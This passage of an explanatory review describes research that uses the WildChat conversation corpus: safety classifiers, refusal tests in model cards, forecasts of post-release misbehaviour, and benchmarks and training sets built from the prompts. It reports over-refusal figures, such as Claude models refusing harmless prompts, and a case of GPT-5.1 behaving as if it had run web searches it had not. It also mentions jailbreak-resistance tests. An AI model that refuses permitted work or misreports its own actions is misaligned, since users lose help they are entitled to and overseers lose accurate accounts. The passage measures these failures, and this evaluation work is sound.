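The gap is widest for harmful prompts, at about six points, and is under two points for refusals. Liu and colleagues built RealGuard, so they had an interest in it ranking first, but others report a similar gap on harmful replies. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports averages of 82.4 for WildGuard and 84.1 for the larger Qwen3Guard.

WildGuard needs the whole reply before it can judge it, a limitation these scores don't capture. Chatbots usually show their answers word by word, so by then a user may already have read the harmful part. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a much smaller model that scores each token as it appears and can cut the reply off. The paper credits WildGuard with adding refusal detection to moderation and uses WildGuardTest as one of its six English benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent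 Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a new model trained on WildGuard's dataset. When tested on WildJailbreak, the model wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless prompts.

### Tests at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have also used WildChat's conversations directly to test whether their models refuse requests appropriately. Anthropic's 2024 *Claude 3 Model Card* describes a test with toxic and non-toxic conversations, in which a good model should refuse most of the toxic ones and few of the others. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* gives the figures.

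| Refusal rate | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic WildChat prompts | 96.4% | 92.0% | 93.6% | 90.0% |
| Non-toxic WildChat prompts | 11.0% | 11.9% | 8.8% | 6.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 1.7% | 8.3% | 36.6% | 33.1% |

The last two rows both measure needless refusals, but the models rank very differently on them. Claude 3 Haiku looks the least over-cautious on WildChat but refuses a third of the XSTest questions, probably because those questions all sound dangerous and few ordinary prompts do. A developer who checked only one of the two would misjudge how often a model refuses needlessly.

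Refusing 11% of harmless prompts also seems like a lot. Anthropic counts all of these refusals as incorrect, but some may have been justified, because WildChat's labels miss much toxic content. Unless Anthropic balanced the sample by subject, the toxic row mostly measures whether Claude declines to write erotica.

OpenAI's test avoids that problem. For its o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) took the 200 WildChat conversations whose last user message scored highest in each category of its moderation classifier. An automatic grader then checked whether each model's reply broke OpenAI's policy. GPT-4o gave an acceptable reply 94.5% of the time and o1 98%. OpenAI used XSTest, not WildChat, to test for needless refusals.

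The GPT-4.5 card (OpenAI, 2025) reports the same test, on which GPT-4.5 also scored 98%. By then the test was too easy to separate GPT-4.5 from o1, although they scored 0.34 and 0.87 on StrongReject, a test of resistance to well-known jailbreaks. The messages with the highest moderation scores, which the test uses, are probably the most blatant ones, and a modern model has little trouble recognising them.

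### Predicting failures before release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to forecast how often a new OpenAI model will misbehave after its public release. The team took ordinary conversations between users and an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader counted the bad replies, and their rate served as the forecast. Only OpenAI can do this with its private logs, so the team also tried the method with 100,000 random WildChat conversations for each of three models.

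The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In 63.9% of cases, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better, compared with 50% for guessing. This is better than one might have expected from prompts that were two to three years old and came from an unusual group of users.

Some forecasts missed by much more than the average. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion post, covered five models and 19 kinds of bad behaviour, and 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. If the forecast is one bad reply in 1,000, the true rate could therefore be anywhere from one in 11,000 to one in 90. Forecasts this accurate can separate common failures from very rare ones, but can't show whether a model has become slightly safer.

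WildChat's old prompts can still expose faults that no model in its first release could have had. For example, GPT-5.1 repeatedly used its web search tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, and it did this on WildChat prompts at about the same rate as in real use.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies, using 10,000 WildChat prompts and an OpenAI model as the judge. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that their judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same order, but it was also from OpenAI, so it doesn't rule out this bias.

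The forecasts were least accurate for behaviour related to agentic work, where a model uses tools and carries out a task in many steps. Six of the 19 categories fall into this group, including false claims to have finished a job, and their forecast errors were about 37 times as large as those for the other 13. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

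## Benchmarks and training data made from the prompts

WildChat's creators held back some conversations from release for use in WildBench, a test of how well models handle difficult requests from real users. In *WildBench* (2024), Lin, Deng and colleagues argue that earlier tests were too easy or too narrow. AlpacaEval includes questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?" and more than 20 requests for recipes. Arena-Hard takes its tasks from visitors to Chatbot Arena, and over 57% of those tasks involve writing or fixing code.

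### From a million conversations to 1,024 tasks

The team discarded messages of fewer than 10 or more than 3,000 tokens, conversations of more than five turns, and anything toxic or not in English. To remove near-duplicates, they used a model that turns each request into numbers representing its meaning, and dropped requests whose similarity to another exceeded 0.9, where 1 is identical. They also kept only the last conversation from each device, so that a heavy user could not fill the test with versions of one story.

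GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus then rated the difficulty of each task on a five-point scale. The team removed a task only if all three models rated it easy or very easy. They drew 1,500 of the remaining tasks at random, keeping the mix of task types close to WildChat's. Human reviewers then removed the nonsensical ones, leaving 1,024. The average request is 979 characters long, compared with 165 in AlpacaEval and 406 in Arena-Hard.

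WildBench's tasks are therefore similar in type to WildChat's but deliberately harder. WildChat's users were also unusually keen, and Hicke and Tomlinson warn that tests and models derived from the corpus may not suit the average chatbot user. A high WildBench score is better evidence that a model can handle long, demanding requests than that most people would prefer it.

### How WildBench grades an answer

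One WildBench task is a user's request for a poetic essay on the G20 summit with more than 1,200 words, plenty of data and some ancient Indian historical references. No single correct answer exists, so each task has a checklist of 5 to 10 questions, such as whether the essay is long enough and whether it has the Indian references. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote the checklists, and people reviewed them. GPT-4-Turbo then serves as the LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. It works through the checklist and explains its reasoning before giving a verdict.

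For the simpler measure, WB-Score, the judge grades each answer from 1 to 10. A grade of 5 is borderline acceptable, so the team rescales each grade S to (S − 5) × 2. The leaderboard shows the average multiplied by ten, so an average grade of 7.5 appears as 50. GPT-4o led the original leaderboard with 65.3, which corresponds to an average grade of about 8.3.

WB-Reward compares the model's answer with those of three baseline models: GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B-chat. The model gets +1 for a much better answer, +0.5 for a slightly better one, 0 for a tie, −0.5 for a slightly worse one and −1 for a much worse one. If its answer is slightly better than GPT-4-Turbo's and much better than the other two, its reward for that task is (0.5 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.83.

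LLM judges tend to favour long answers, so a slight win counts as a tie if the winning answer is more than K characters longer. With K set to 500, a model that slightly beat GPT-4-Turbo with an answer 600 characters longer would score 0 for that comparison, and its reward would fall to 0.67. An answer judged much better still earns the full point, whatever its length.

### Agreement with human voters

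Lin and colleagues checked both measures against Chatbot Arena's ratings for hard English prompts. The table gives Pearson correlations, where 1 means the two sets of scores lie on a straight line.

| Test | Six top models | All 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward (K = 500) | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| WB-Score | 0.955 | 0.940 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.925 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 0.892 | 0.951 |
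| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.865 | 0.952 |

The paper's headline correlations, 0.98 and 0.95, cover only the six top models. With so few models, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval around 0.984 that runs from about 0.86 to almost 1, which easily includes Arena-Hard's 0.909. Across all 14 models, WB-Score does slightly worse than AlpacaEval. The team also chose K = 500 for the length rule because it gave the best agreement with human judgment. This inflates the result slightly, although the results in the table would be much the same without the rule.

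These correlations show that an LLM judge can reproduce the ranking of Chatbot Arena's voters, which WB-Score does for about $5 in 10 minutes. That is useful, but it does not show that the voters were right. A voter comparing two essays on the G20 is unlikely to check the data in either, and an LLM judge with the same preference for confident, well-organised answers would make the same choice. GPT-4-Turbo's possible bias towards OpenAI's models is less of a concern, because the ranking hardly changed when the team used Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large as the judge.

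WildBench's harder tasks seem to measure something that AlpacaEval misses. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat the standard 70-billion version on AlpacaEval, 44.7% to 34.4%. On WildBench it lost, 53.9 to 60.4, though it did about as well on creative and information-seeking tasks.

WildBench was still in some use after Mistral released a new family of models in late 2025. LLM Stats' *Wild Bench* leaderboard lists only eight models, with Mistral Large 3 first at 68.5%. The much smaller Ministral 3 scores 68.5% in its 14-billion-parameter version and 66.8% in its 8-billion-parameter version. All three are above GPT-4o's 65.3 from 2024, if the judge and settings were the same. The scores are well short of 100, which would require a perfect 10 on every task, but the test is probably no longer good at separating strong models when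 a small model comes within two points of a far larger one.

Holding WildBench's tasks back from WildChat reduces but doesn't remove the risk that models are trained on them. WildBench has a public validation set, which anyone could train on. Since the team kept the last conversation from each device, the public corpus may also contain the same user's earlier attempts at much the same task.

### Checking what models know

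*WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) used WildChat to test whether models make things up. GPT-3.5 extracted proper names from non-toxic English messages, and GPT-4o removed mistakes and ambiguous names. The team searched Google for each name, saved the readable pages among the top ten results, and dropped names that had none. This left 7,919 people, places and things, including Nigeria and Lunatic Fridge IPA. About 52% had no Wikipedia page among their sources, whereas earlier tests had relied on Wikipedia alone.

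The researchers asked 15 models for a paragraph about each name and got 118,785 answers. Software split every answer into single claims, looked for passages in the saved pages relevant to each claim, and checked whether those passages supported it. The percentages of supported claims below leave out answers in which a model declined to give information.

| Model | Names it answered about | Claims supported | Claims about people supported |
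|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72.6% | 93.4% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.5% | 92.3% | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.9% | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.1% | 87.0% | 81.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.1% | 75.1% | 58.9% |

Claude 3 Haiku ranks first largely because it declined to answer about many of the harder names. On the 5,891 names that all five leading models answered, 95.1% of GPT-4o's claims were supported, compared with 93.7% of Haiku's. These percentages are inflated by trivial claims such as "the University of Cambridge is a university". On a stricter score, which counts an answer only if every claim in it is supported, GPT-4o got 39.7% on the same names.

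The strict score is probably too harsh. The researchers read the claims marked as unsupported for 50 of the names and found that 19% to 27% of them, depending on the model, were not real mistakes. For GPT-4o, these false alarms amount to about 1.5% of all its claims. If they were evenly spread, with around 27 claims in an answer, roughly a third of flawless answers would fail. The researchers checked only claims that the software had rejected, so this doesn't measure how many errors the software missed.

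All eight models in the Wikipedia comparison had lower strict scores for names without a Wikipedia page, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 fell the most. Models are probably less accurate about obscure things, but some of the drop could come from the checking. The web may have less information about these names, which would make it harder for the software to confirm a true claim, and the researchers did not report false alarms separately for them.

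Three of the four models with web search did better with it switched on, but Perplexity's Sonar-Large did worse. Among 119 unsupported claims from Cohere's Command R models, the most common problem was that the model had found the right information but misreported it (43.7%). The model failed to find the right page in only 4.2% of cases.

WildHallucinations takes only the names of things that WildChat users mentioned, so the paragraphs it requests may not be what those users wanted. For example, the person who mentioned Lunatic Fridge IPA may have been asking for an advertisement.

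### Training on the conversations

In the original WildChat paper, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 on the conversations collected up to 16 July 2023 and called the result WildLlama. It scored 6.35 on MT-Bench, against 6.26 for Meta's own Llama-2 Chat, 6.13 for Vicuna (an earlier open chatbot) and 7.94 for GPT-3.5. The 0.09-point lead over Llama-2 Chat is too small to mean much on a test of 80 questions, and WildLlama scored lower than Llama-2 Chat on the follow-up questions (5.90 against 6.12). The result was still useful in 2023, because Zhao and colleagues had reached the level of a company's chatbot by training on raw logs.

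Ai2 later used WildChat to train models it released for general use. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe a family of chatbots of the same name, built on Meta's Llama 3.1. They fine-tuned the models partly on 100,000 WildChat prompts with GPT-4 replies, which made up about 11% of the fine-tuning examples. They also put 100,000 WildChat prompts into the pool for preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Like Mireshghallah and colleagues, they preferred WildChat to ShareGPT because WildChat's users had consented. The training data also includes examples from WildJailbreak.

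To see what WildChat contributed, Lambert and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion version without it.

| Fine-tuning mix | Average of all tests | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 60.1 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 7.5 | 95.2 |

The drop in the average is small but probably real, since repeating the full training with different random seeds changed the average by only 0.3 points. WildChat mostly helped with open-ended chat. It didn't help with mathematics, and the safety score was better without it, perhaps because the team used the version that keeps the toxic conversations. The team also removed 5.4% of the WildChat examples because they overlapped with the safety tests.

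### The same questions with new answers

A model fine-tuned on WildChat's original replies learns to write like the GPT models of 2023 and 2024. *WILDCHAT-50M* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025) measured how much the replies matter. Feuer and Hegde had 54 versions of open models (half a billion to 104 billion parameters) write new replies to the prompts in WildChat-1M. This took about 10,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. Because the prompts stay the same, any difference between models trained on two sets of replies should come from the replies.

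They then fine-tuned copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 250,000 conversations each, varying only which model wrote the answers. IFEval tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions, such as a word limit, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

| Model that wrote the answers | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.0% | 37% | 30% |
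| Jamba 1.5 Mini 52B | 25.1% | 26% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9% | 34% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.1% | 38% | 33% |
| Qwen2 7B | 17.3% | 29% | 30% |
| Command R+ 104B | 13.4% | 28% | 32% |

Changing which model wrote the training answers tripled the score on AlpacaEval but barely changed the score on knowledge. A model's size did not reliably predict how well its answers worked as training data, and the largest model's answers led to the worst AlpacaEval result. Mixing answers from several models did not help.

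Fine-tuning the small model on a larger model's answers passed on style more reliably than skill or knowledge. In answers to 80 test questions, Qwen2.5 used bold text 741 times and its copy 808 times, while Llama 3.3 used it 406 times and its copy 331 times. On six benchmarks, the better of the two original models had the better copy only half the time, which is what you would expect by chance. Feuer and Hegde also found that the LLM judge usually preferred the copy of Qwen2.5 to the copy of Llama 3.3, but preferred Llama 3.3 itself to either. In four of the five cases where the judge ruled against Llama 3.3's copy but for Llama 3.3 itself, it cited factual accuracy.

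Feuer and Hegde used these results to build a training mix called Re-Wild. It contains 246,750 WildChat conversations with answers from Qwen2.5, 99,800 multiple-choice knowledge questions and 20,000 algebra problems. In total, it has about 40% as many examples as the Tülu 3 fine-tuning mix. The same base model did better on average across nine benchmarks when trained on Re-Wild than on the Tülu 3 mix, particularly in chat and following instructions.

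This is good evidence that well-chosen answers can make up for a smaller dataset, but not that Re-Wild is the better mix for every purpose. Tülu 3's mix has over 140,000 coding examples and about 110,000 on safety and appropriate refusals, and the nine benchmarks test neither. The comparison also stops after fine-tuning, before the preference training and reinforcement learning that finish a Tülu 3 model. In the 8-billion-parameter version, those later stages raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.4 to 34.5.

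*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a later family of Ai2's open models, reports that the team added more WildChat prompts and also replaced the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with answers from GPT-4.1. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reused the Olmo 3 training data, lists 302,406 WildChat examples for fine-tuning, about 14% of the total, and 30,248 for preference training.

Other projects use WildChat conversations indirectly when they reuse Ai2's data. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes models for Wolof, a West African language, and lists 27,284 training examples under "Chat & WildChat" in the Olmo 3 preference data. The preferred answers in that group average 383 tokens and the rejected ones 804, so the data should push a model towards shorter replies, although LLM judges usually score longer ones higher.

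New answers solve only part of the problem. GPT-4.1 is now out of date too, and a model trained on its answers can pick up its mistakes and habits. Later messages in a conversation also respond to the reply the user originally saw. If a user wrote "that's wrong, the function takes two arguments" and the new answer already has two, the complaint makes no sense. This affects only conversations with more than one turn, but developers need those to teach a model to handle follow-ups. Feuer and Hegde also left the users' messages unchanged and warn that these may still contain personal information.

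Repetition in WildChat is easier to fix. *Flipping the Dialogue* describes models trained to write the user's side of a conversation, so that chatbots can be tested without human volunteers. Removing near-duplicates left 384,336 conversations for this work. The age of ChatGPT's replies matters less here because the models learn from what people typed.

### Learning from complaints

Users' reactions can also show which replies were bad. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to search 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations for 18 signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as thanks, praise, a request for revision or a complaint about an error. GPT-4o found satisfaction in 5,447 conversations and dissatisfaction in 13,582. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with human readers was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, similar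 to the agreement between people.

The researchers turned these reactions into 20,281 pairs of answers for preference training. In the main version, the reply that annoyed the user becomes the rejected answer. GPT-4o summarises what the user wanted, such as a shorter and more direct reply, then follows that summary to write the preferred answer. Its instructions also require a safe answer, because some users wanted explicit or harmful material.

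Shi and colleagues trained three small open models on these pairs. For comparison, they trained other copies on 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. GPT-4o wrote two new answers to each of these prompts and chose the better one. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length.

| Model | Before training | WildFeedback | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
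| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 34.9% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3 | 22.9% | 34.2% | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 39.4% | 40.6% |

The paper describes WildFeedback as consistently better, but Qwen 2 did better with UltraFeedback. Both datasets raised the scores by roughly 8 to 12 points, so most of the gain probably comes from training on GPT-4o's answers. The users' feedback can explain only the difference between the last two columns, and even that may partly reflect the different prompts. The evidence for feedback is stronger in a second version, where each model wrote its own answers and the WildFeedback copies scored higher for all three models, by 1.3 to 4.3 points.

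On 540 held-out WildChat tasks, with GPT-4o again as the judge, the Llama 3 copy trained on WildFeedback beat the copy trained on UltraFeedback 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8% of the time. Its win rate rose to 50.8% when GPT-4o was also given a summary of what the user had wanted. GPT-4o agreed with human graders 57% of the time, while the graders agreed with each other 63% of the time.

Most users say nothing when a reply is good enough, so the dataset mainly reflects people who complained. Requests for revision in WildChat are also ambiguous, because some of the heaviest users may simply have enjoyed asking for the same scene again.
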